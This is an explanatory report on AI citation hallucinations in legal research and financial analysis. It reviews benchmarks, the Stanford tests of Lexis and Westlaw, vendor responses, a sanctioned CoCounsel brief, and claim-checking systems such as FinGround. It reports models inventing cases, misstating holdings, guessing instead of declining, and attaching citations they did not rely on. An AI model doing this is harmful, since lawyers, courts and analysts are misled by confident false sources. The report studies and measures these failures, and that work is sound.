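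Liu and colleagues at Princeton then compared eight ChatGPT models on a task closer to real use. They collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and worked backward to prompts that might have produced them. In one prompt, the user asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees, describes the plaintiff's finances, and requests relevant cases. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-3.5 and four versions of GPT-4o. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

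The error rates here count only non-existent citations and mismatched case names. The GPT-3.5 models had rates of around 25%, and the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, had a rate of 1.23%. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, had a rate of 6.57%, about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate but five times that of the best GPT-4o release. The increase over GPT-4o was statistically significant (p = 0.001). These are minimum rates because they exclude real cases cited for claims they do not support.

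Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web, which matters a great deal here. Their charts label the models with dated names, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", that developers use to call a model directly. A model called this way normally searches only if the developer turns search on, so the models probably wrote from memory. ChatGPT users at the time may have had a different experience. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes that ChatGPT searched the web by default in a comparison of legal research tools published in October 2025.

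The paper concludes that the trend will not correct itself as models improve, but eight models from one company are too few to support that. Each was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at the time, which suits a study of what self-represented litigants use but leaves out the stronger models available to paying customers. The researchers, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, are more careful in their own summary in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, saying only that rates for free or low-cost models are probably not improving. The 6.57% figure should not be applied to the GPT-6 models OpenAI has since released.

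### More citations to check

The newer models in the experiment also wrote more citations per document. The average across all eight models was about 11. If errors are independent, a document with 10 citations at GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23% has about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a document with 20 has about a 22% chance. At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance with 20 citations is about 74%. Checking 20 citations also takes more work than checking 10, regardless of how many are false.

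GPT-4o also cited less familiar cases than GPT-3.5 did. Later courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's output more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. A lawyer may recognize a landmark case but will have to look up an obscure one, and free databases are incomplete. About 10% of the citations in the pre-2022 appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected did not turn up in a CourtListener search, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A self-represented litigant who finds nothing there can't tell whether the case is fake or just missing from the database.

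The experiment does not show why the error rate rose again with GPT-5.1. The obscurity of the cases it cited doesn't seem to explain the rise, since GPT-4o cited the least familiar cases of all and still had the lowest rate.

A lower error rate makes spot checks less useful. A lawyer who checks five citations has about a 76% chance of finding a false one at GPT-3.5's error rate, but a 6% chance at a rate of 1.23%. A lawyer who finds none may wrongly conclude that the rest are fine.

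### Asking for authorities without a search

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search access on about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 real US court opinions. In the first task, the model reads a lawyer's description of a problem and has to name the cases the court cited in the original opinion. In the second, it is given a few of those cases and has to name the rest. In the others, it has to spot an altered citation, identify a case from anonymous facts, or say whether a named case supports a stated principle.

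Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both of the first two tasks, with F1 scores of 6.80 and 6.35 out of 100. For comparison, a model that listed five cases and matched one of the court's 14 would score about 10.5. Size and legal training made little difference. On the first task, Llama 3.1 scored 1.47 with 8 billion parameters and 3.82 with 70 billion, and SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored 3.77.

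These scores make the models look worse than they are. A lawyer could answer the same question well with cases other than the ones the court chose. The scoring also compares volume and page numbers, so a model that cites the right case from another series of reports gets no credit. And the answers had a limit of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, which left little room for a long list.

The paper reports a *Misleading Answer Rate*, which is the share of low-scoring answers (40 or less on the three tasks that ask for cases) that named a specific case or citation instead of declining. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, and 89% for GPT-5 mini. This shows that the models hardly ever declined, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict. It does not show that 94% of all answers contained invented cases, because the rate covers only low-scoring answers, and some of those named real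 cases that the court had not cited.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but their scoring makes the evidence for this weaker than it appears. When asked to identify a case from its facts, a model that names the wrong case still earns two of five points, or 40 out of 100, and 18 of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. On the altered citations, a model that called every citation wrong and never supplied the right one would also score 40, and 16 models scored between 41 and 48.

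The researchers told three smaller models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. The Misleading Answer Rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. Such an instruction can make some models decline more often, but it can't provide citations they never stored, and the number of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

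### When the right authority is missing

The most recent evidence comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), which tested models available in October 2026 on CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. In each passage, the court cites a case and summarizes its holding in parentheses. The summary is blanked out, and the model has to pick it from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

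| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Answered "none" when the correct holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, did worst, but Claude Haiku 5.5 was only slightly better, so a newer model is not necessarily more cautious. Gemini's lead over the other models was much larger than the difference between older and newer models.

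Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions with no correct option, but it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the questions where the correct holding was listed. Another decision model, pplx-decider, picked a wrong holding 56.5% of the time, so the design alone does not guarantee caution.

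Combining two models helped more. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is probably a good trade for a lawyer, since an extra lookup takes minutes and a false citation can lead to a sanction.

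When they saw only a case's citation, the strongest models also picked the right holding from a list about three times in four, compared with one time in five for random guessing. The older models gave only 42 correct answers out of 300, but they had to state the holding themselves. That is harder than recognizing it in a list, which a lawyer drafting a brief does not usually have.

Demir's results can't simply be treated as a continuation of the Princeton series. They come from a multiple-choice test of mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, and they measure how often a model attaches the wrong holding to a real case rather than how often it invents a case. They also don't establish whether Charlotin is right to credit better models for the recent slowdown in reported court cases. Running the 92 Princeton prompts on current models, once with web search and once without, would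 be a more direct test.

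## How far does retrieval reduce citation errors in legal research?

A tool that searches a legal database before answering gives the model real opinions to work from, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct citations from memory. In the best independent test, from 2024, legal tools with retrieval gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a search. Most of the remaining errors seem to be misstatements of what a real source says.

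### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a lawyer asks whether California police may search a car without a warrant because the driver can't produce identification. *In re Arturo D.* once allowed a limited search of this kind, but the state's supreme court overruled it in *People v. Lopez*.

Before the lawyer asks the question, the developer splits every document in the collection into short passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, used passages of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. A passage that short might state the old rule from *Arturo D.* and stop before the court rejects it. A passage from a dissent may contain nothing that identifies it as one, so the model could present the dissenting judge's view as the holding.

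The collection can also contain errors. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions to his sanctions order. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the fake opinion and linked the citations in it, which led to other fake cases. Both companies removed the text within a few days.

The system next searches for passages that resemble the question, either by matching keywords or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Resemblance is a poor guide to legal relevance. A Texas opinion about a driver with no wallet may match the question closely and still be the wrong law for California. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real opinion by a different judge. They suspect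 that the search matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appeared nine times in a short order. When they asked a question that mentioned an airline's motion to dismiss but was about negligence, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

A second program then ranks the results and passes only the top few to the model. Wallat and colleagues retrieved 30 passages and kept five. *Arturo D.* could easily outrank *Lopez* because it answers the question in nearly the lawyer's own words. If *Lopez* comes sixth, the model never receives it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. A ranking program that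 compares only wording will miss most of these factors, so developers have to supply them separately.

After retrieval, the model writes an answer from the question and the passages, and it can confuse the court with the parties. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research said a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the opinion was describing an announcement by the defendant. The model may also rely on its training data instead of the passages, and that data can contain far more text applying an old rule than text abolishing it.

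Finally, the system attaches citations, either while the model writes or in a separate pass, and it can attach one to the wrong sentence. Lexis+ AI described the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court of equity also decide related legal issues, but cited a case that discusses only the unrelated "clean hands" doctrine.

On the California question, Lexis+ AI described the *Arturo D.* rule as good law and cited *Lopez* in support. The researchers could see which documents the tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received, so they couldn't tell which step had failed. Each step in a long process has to be very reliable, because if splitting, searching, ranking, writing and citing each went right 95% of the time, independently, only 77% of answers would be free of errors.

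### Why invented cases mostly disappear

Retrieval helps most with the names and numbers in a citation, which a model writing from memory often gets wrong. The system can copy them from the database record, and the developer can check them against the database before the user sees the answer. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that a citation without a link in Lexis+ AI is one the company could not validate.

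The model still has to compose the sentence beside the citation, and no database field records whether *Lopez* supports that sentence. Magesh and colleagues' tables list 20 errors from the three legal tools, and none is an invented case. Four of the ten Westlaw examples state the opposite of what the court held. In one, the tool cited the Supreme Court's *Robers v. United States* for the idea that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Court had held that the collateral does not count.

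These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. Tools that use retrieval also still invent some sources. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) noticed the same pattern, saying the Westlaw and Lexis assistants "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. In the defender's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not support that answer.

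Court records also contain many real authorities cited for propositions they do not support. Demir counts 933 matters with this error among the 2,203 then in Charlotin's database (42%). The database rarely identifies the tool, though, so it is unclear how many of these errors came from products with retrieval.

### The Stanford tests of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024. With one exception, they had not tried the questions on the tools beforehand, so they could not have picked the ones that made the tools look worst.

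Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam practice problems. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or on law that had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

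The researchers graded every answer by hand. Even a long answer counted as a hallucination if it contained one false statement or misrepresented source. A grader who had not seen the first labels regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. The hallucination rate for GPT-4 in the table comes from LLRX, which reproduces the study's chart.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
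| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 17% |
| GPT-4, without search | – | – | 43% |

People often misquote these figures. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) gives 17–33% as the share of responses with fabricated citations, but that rate also covers other errors.

The similar hallucination rates in the table for Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI are misleading because Ask Practical Law AI often declined to answer. It searched only practice guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and a little under half for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly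 more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's answers had averaged 350 words with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%. Length may therefore account for roughly half the gap between the two products, though a lawyer still has to check the whole answer.

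The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the benefit of retrieval a little. To make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, the researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so the fall from 43% for GPT-4 to 33% for Westlaw may be the study's closest thing to a before-and-after test, though Thomson Reuters had added much more than a search engine.

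Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI tool hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. In these cases, the tool had apparently found useful documents but misread them. A hallucination could have more than one cause. These figures suggest that better search should have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, and that Westlaw should have gained more from a stronger language model.

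### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company told Artificial Lawyer that this was the wrong tool for researching primary law and that the researchers should have used AI-Assisted Research. Stanford replied that it had asked for that product several times and that the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran their questions on it in late May 2024. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, partly because it answered far more of the questions.

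Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters that internal tests had shown about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never saw. Magesh and colleagues answer in the published paper that they wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the marketing suggested. They were not trying to estimate the error rate in everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask.

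Dahn's objection is partly fair, because 33% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a lawyer's next Westlaw answer will be wrong. But the tools did best on the strangest questions, those with false premises, so dropping them would not have improved the results. Dahn's own figure also implies an error in about one answer in ten, whereas a Thomson Reuters executive had said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The post includes no questions or grades that an outsider could check.

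LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate. It also advertised its lead over Thomson Reuters in a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses*. In the post, the company repeats its narrow promise about linked citations and says it does not promise perfection. It seems to have softened some of its wording since. Magesh and colleagues quote a sentence promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but the matching sentence in the post now reads "100% authority-backed".

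LexisNexis's stronger objection was that it had released a second version of its retrieval system in late April 2024, just as the researchers finished testing the first. The researchers accept that their results do not cover the second version.

### Tests since 2024

According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw released its own, CoCounsel, that August. Neither was part of the Stanford study. Williams notes that the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged a lack of independent studies and benchmarks, although lawyers have a duty to understand the limits of the tools they use.

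The most substantial later test is the *Vals Legal AI Report* (VLAIR, 2025). Vals AI, a benchmarking company, tested three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which searched the web by default, on 200 research questions from large US law firms. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Vals AI dropped one question because of a wording error.

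The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored an average of six points higher for the quality of their sources. On the overall score, which combines accuracy, sources and presentation, the four AI products got between 74% and 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

Searching the open web seems to have found the right answer about as often as searching a legal database, but the database helped the user find something worth citing. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it said so but then answered from memory, and the graders sometimes gave it partial credit. A lawyer could use such an answer as a lead but could not cite it.

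The lawyers' score shows that people make research errors too, which the Stanford study did not measure. But their lower score doesn't mean they were wrong more often. They wrote shorter answers that left out parts of the model answer, and they received fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

These scores can't be compared with the Stanford rates. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% accuracy does not mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI also told each product which jurisdiction to search, for example federal case law, which removed one of the main sources of error in legal retrieval. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by 14 points on average, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Everyone fell short in some way on the only question that asked for a survey of all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes LexisNexis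 promising that its 50-state tool does in minutes what once took weeks, but Vals AI did not test that tool.

The market leaders are missing from Vals AI's legal research report, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to take part in this one. Any participant could also withdraw before publication, which probably favors good results because a vendor with a bad score could leave. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer. The report is decent evidence that retrieval products can answer research questions well, but it doesn't cover Westlaw or Lexis.

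### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal, Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious of a brief partly because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The defendant was challenging a longer sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, one of the newer products, to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

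The brief contained three fabricated quotations, although every authority that the court questioned was real. It also said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the Sixth Circuit had upheld it. The brief cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case that lacked evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded doing so, and won because of how the lower court had counted the participants. Howe agreed that the quotations came from the AI and that the brief misrepresented both cases.

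The court removed Howe from the appeal, refused to pay him for it, and referred him for possible discipline. The court warned that lawyers must understand how a tool can fail "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited Magesh and colleagues.

*Farris* shows that a lawyer can use a product from a major legal publisher and still file false quotations from real cases, but not how often this happens. The judges relied on Howe's admission and did not test CoCounsel, so it is unclear whether the software retrieved *Washington* and misquoted it or generated the quotation without retrieving the case. Drafting a brief also differs from answering a research question, and is arguably harder, because the draft has to favor one side. Vals AI did not test products on finding material to support a particular argument.

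According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The evidence in that case is also an admission.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A correct citation can still be unfaithful if the model answered from its training and added the source afterward, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document causally affected the statement.

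Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents, on everyday questions with answers in Wikipedia. After the model had answered with citations, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence for an answer, so a new citation to that document suggests that the model was matching words.

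When the researchers pasted the phrase onto a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages count only cases in which the second answer repeated the original phrase.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in an experiment designed to elicit such citations, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also covered only one model and phrases of a few words, and it assumed that adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer. The researchers acknowledge that checking this assumption would require examining the model's internal workings, as *How Do LLMs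 Cite?* later did with other models. The experiment does show that a model can attach a citation because the words match, which is a risk in law because many irrelevant passages contain the right words.

Faithfulness makes little difference to a lawyer who reads the cited case, but it matters more when the law has changed. Magesh and colleagues asked Westlaw's tool about the equity clean-up doctrine. It stated the rule correctly with a citation, then added an exception without one. The exception came from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted a lawyer to the problem but left the overruled exception in the answer. A lawyer should therefore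 check the uncited sentences first in an otherwise well-cited answer.

The difference also matters when the source is a client's own document. Suppose a lawyer asks how much notice a contract requires, and the tool answers "30 days" with a link to the termination clause. If the model took that number from similar contracts in its training data, the answer will be wrong when a client's contract has a different notice period. The lawyer can test for this by changing the period to 47 days in a copy of the contract and asking again. If the answer is still 30 days, the model isn't using the clause it cites.

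## How are financial figures tied to their sources?

A legal citation usually leads to a sentence that the reader can compare with the claim. Many financial figures are computed from several table cells, so no sentence in the source states them. Even a figure copied from a table means little without its unit, period and company, which may appear elsewhere on the page. Current AI models more often attach a correct number to the wrong company, period or unit than miscopy a number from a filing, which they rarely do.

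### A valid link and a wrong margin

Suppose a company's annual report contains these lines, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,580 | 1,396 |

The gross margin for 2025 is:

(4,200 − 1,580) / 4,200 = 62.4%

If an AI tool miscalculates a percentage as 64.2% and links to the source table, the citation is valid but the number is wrong. A checker has to redo the calculation to find the error.

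Even that may not be enough. The model may have swapped two digits, or it may have used the wrong column:

(3,900 − 1,396) / 3,900 = 64.2%

In that case the arithmetic is correct, so a checker that took the model's inputs as given would approve the answer. The checker also has to confirm that the inputs are for 2025.

Misreading a table's units can make a dollar figure wrong by a factor of a thousand. The margin is the same whether the table is in thousands or millions, but the gross profit could be $2.62 million or $2.62 billion. The words "in millions" often appear only once, above the table, so a system that splits filings into short passages can easily lose them.

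Restatements can also distort comparisons. Suppose the next annual report restates the 2025 cost of revenue as 1,630, which lowers the margin from 62.4% to 61.2%. An analyst who compares the original margin with a 2026 margin calculated on the new basis may see a decline that is partly due to the accounting change. A citation for the figure should therefore identify the filing as well as the cells.

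### FinanceBench and the first tests

In 2023 Islam and colleagues published FinanceBench, a test built on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), it has more than 10,000 questions, each with an answer and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the time. That figure includes refusals, so it is not a hallucination rate.

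Many of the questions were simple. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorts the 141 usable public questions by difficulty. Of these, 53 ask for a single data point and 47 for a complex metric that combines several.

FinanceBench is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, write that recent models have largely mastered simple extraction from filings. They had three AI judges compare the difficulty of questions from several benchmarks, and every FinanceBench question fell into the easy group.

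### How FinGround checks an answer

FinGround, the system that Guo and colleagues built, treats an answer as a draft and checks it claim by claim.

It begins by searching the filings for both text and tables. A small classifier sorts each question as simple, moderate or complex. Simple questions get a keyword search, moderate ones add a search by meaning and a search of tables, and complex ones alternate between searching and reasoning. To match a question to a table, the system calculates:

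score = 0.6 × similarity to the cell + 0.4 × similarity to the column header

The header matters because a question about costs in 2025 resembles the heading "2025" more than the bare number 1,580. For the same reason, FinGround keeps rows, columns and headers together when it splits a filing into passages. Without this step, 23% of table citations pointed to the wrong cells.

The system then splits the answer into single claims and assigns each to one of six types. For example, the sentence "Revenue rose to $4.2 billion in 2025, for a gross margin of 64.2%" contains a numerical claim (the revenue), a comparative one (that revenue rose) and a computational one (the margin). The other three types cover dates, facts about people or companies, and references to regulations.

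The system checks each claim according to its type. For a numerical claim, it compares the value, unit, period and company with a table cell. For a computational claim, it picks one of 47 formula templates, fetches the inputs and recomputes the figure, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. The 64.2% margin fails this check because it is almost 3% too high.

Each claim is then labeled supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If the search finds no relevant evidence, the claim counts as unverifiable. This rule is sensible, since a claim could otherwise pass just because the search failed.

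Finally, FinGround rewrites the contradicted and unverifiable claims, searching again if necessary, and adds citations that name the document, table, row and column. A user checking a gross margin would need two such references, one for revenue and one for cost.

The rewriting can introduce mistakes. In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained a new error. For example, an answer said that a company's operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but the increase calculated from the filing is 1.1.

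### Fewer unsupported claims, similar accuracy

Guo and colleagues compared FinGround with other systems on FinanceBench and two older benchmarks. FinQA's questions require several steps of arithmetic on earnings reports, and TAT-QA's combine tables and text. The table's first three columns give the share of claims that were contradicted or unverifiable, and the last gives the share of questions answered correctly.

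| System | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with basic retrieval | 34.7% | 31.5% | 43.8% | 63.9% |
| FActScore | 25.3% | 22.7% | 32.4% | 66.2% |
| CRAG | 23.8% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 67.0% |
| Self-RAG | 22.1% | 18.4% | 28.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 18.6% | 15.2% | 22.4% | 71.9% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 71.2% |

FActScore is a general-purpose fact checker, while CRAG and Self-RAG assess their own search results. The average rate of unsupported claims was 4.1% for FinGround, compared with 18.7% for the strongest baseline, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy was nearly the same.

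FinGround's overall accuracy is reported as 71.2%, but the simple average of its accuracy on the three benchmarks is 73.8%. For every baseline, the overall figure equals that average. The paper labels the column "unconditional", so FinGround's lower figure may count withheld answers as wrong. Either way, accuracy moved by less than two points.

Another comparison suggests that checking claims does little to help a model answer more questions correctly. When GPT-4o received the same search results as FinGround on FinQA, its rate of unsupported claims fell from 18.6% to 11.3%, still three times FinGround's rate. But it answered 75.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than FinGround's 75.1%. Better search helped the model find the answer, and checking mostly removed false or unsupported statements.

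An answer from FinGround is therefore much less likely to contain an invented figure, but about as likely to be wrong overall. For example, if a user asks for the 2025 margin, the tool might reply, "Gross margin was 64.2% in 2024." The filing supports that claim, but the claim doesn't answer the question. Such an error may be harder to notice because every statement in the answer has a good citation. Even among the claims that FinGround marked as supported, about one in 19 was inaccurate.

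A system can also keep its hallucination rate low by leaving out claims. When FinGround deleted bad claims instead of rewriting them, its hallucination rate stayed the same but its overall accuracy fell to 63.8%. Buyers comparing products should therefore ask for both the hallucination rate and overall accuracy.

These results have other limits. One of the three researchers works at Stellaris AI, which helped fund the study, and the team was preparing FinGround for commercial-style deployment when they wrote the paper. They trained FinGround's detector on 3,200 financial examples, while the baselines adapted for comparison received only 500 or 1,000. The models are also old. The main baseline is a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the detector is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A current model would probably make fewer unsupported claims, leaving less for a checker to remove.

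### The pilot with 24 analysts

Guo and colleagues let 24 equity research and compliance analysts at one financial services firm use FinGround for four weeks. The analysts submitted 1,847 queries about 43 filings. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, and said cell citations let them verify a claim in seconds rather than minutes. The feature they valued most was an explanation of each conflict, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B". In a survey afterward, 20 of the 24 rated the system at least four out of five for practical acceptability.

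The pilot had no control group, so it can't show that analysts worked faster or made fewer mistakes with FinGround than with ordinary page links. The analysts reported their own times.

The analysts found 27 errors that the system had missed. The paper gives a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 out of 1,847 queries is 1.5%, so the paper's rate must use a different denominator. The true number of misses could be higher, because an analyst who accepted a "supported" label without checking would not have noticed an error.

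About 15 of the 27 claims that FinGround missed in the pilot involved computed figures. In a separate test of 200 computed claims, it caught every error, while FActScore caught 57%. FinGround's results seem to differ between the pilot and the test because of the search. In the pilot, the passages it retrieved didn't contain the inputs for the missed claims, so it couldn't redo the calculations.

FinGround also has trouble with figures that are only slightly wrong. In a test of 50 claims whose values were within 5% of the truth, it caught about 71%. The 64.2% margin is in that range, although the errors FinGround missed tended to be smaller, such as 0.3 percentage points or less. A person skimming a table is also least likely to notice errors that small.

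### Comparing companies and years

Analysts rarely want just one number from one filing. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 7,500 questions, divided equally among those about a single passage, those that compare companies, and those that follow one company over several years. The researchers gave 17 models the passages they needed, so the models did not have to search.

| Task | Average of 17 models | Best model | Human experts |
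|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 28.8% | 57.5% | 92.4% |
| Comparing companies | 10.1% | 43.6% | 82.7% |
| Tracking one company over time | 14.4% | 43.5% | 85.9% |

(The averages come from the paper's full results. Its abstract appears to attach the two drops in accuracy to the wrong tasks.)

Fin-R1, a model with extra training on finance, did best on single passages but scored only 3.3% when comparing companies. GPT-5 with web search led the other two tasks. None of the four models tested on passages retrieved by search exceeded 27% on any task.

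Jiang and colleagues sort the failures into 13 types in four categories:

| Category | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search misses the relevant passage or ranks it too low |
| Generation | The model invents a trend or contradicts the filing |
| Financial reasoning | The model miscalculates or uses a figure from the wrong year |
| Comprehension | The model misreads the question or confuses two companies |

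In one example, a model found the right percentages, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, turning a fall into a rise. Both numbers were in the source, so a checker looking only for matching digits would have passed the answer.

The low scores make false answers look more common than they were, because only complete answers counted as correct. On single passages, GPT-5 was correct 43% of the time, partly correct 41% and incorrect 15%. Most of the models are from 2025 or earlier. Two of the researchers work at Goldman Sachs, whose AI research group funded the study.

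### Longer research tasks in 2026

Newer models do better but still struggle with multi-step work. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has questions aimed at a junior investment banking analyst, some of which require checking figures against later restatements. In June 2026 the leading models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 57.9%, and Claude Fable 5, with 56.3%. These scores include partial credit, and every model answered fewer than 46% of the questions perfectly. The best scores were above 70% for basic extraction and summaries but only about 23% for building financial models.

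*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades the whole derivation as well as the final number. One question is whether the adjusted operating profit of the software company Dayforce would look overstated to someone who considers capitalized software a real cost. The last step is a simple subtraction, $410.5 million minus $90.1 million, which gives $320.4 million. But the scoring guide has 30 items, including the right fiscal year, the official profit figure and each adjustment between that figure and the adjusted profit.

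The best system earned 58.8% of the points, and every system got fewer than 45% of the final answers right. Models differed much less in their arithmetic once they had found the right inputs and definitions, which suggests that many failures happen before the calculation begins and that a calculator alone would not fix them. The scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because the question writers kept only questions that at least two AI systems had already failed. Most of the researchers work at Rogo, which has its own financial research agent.

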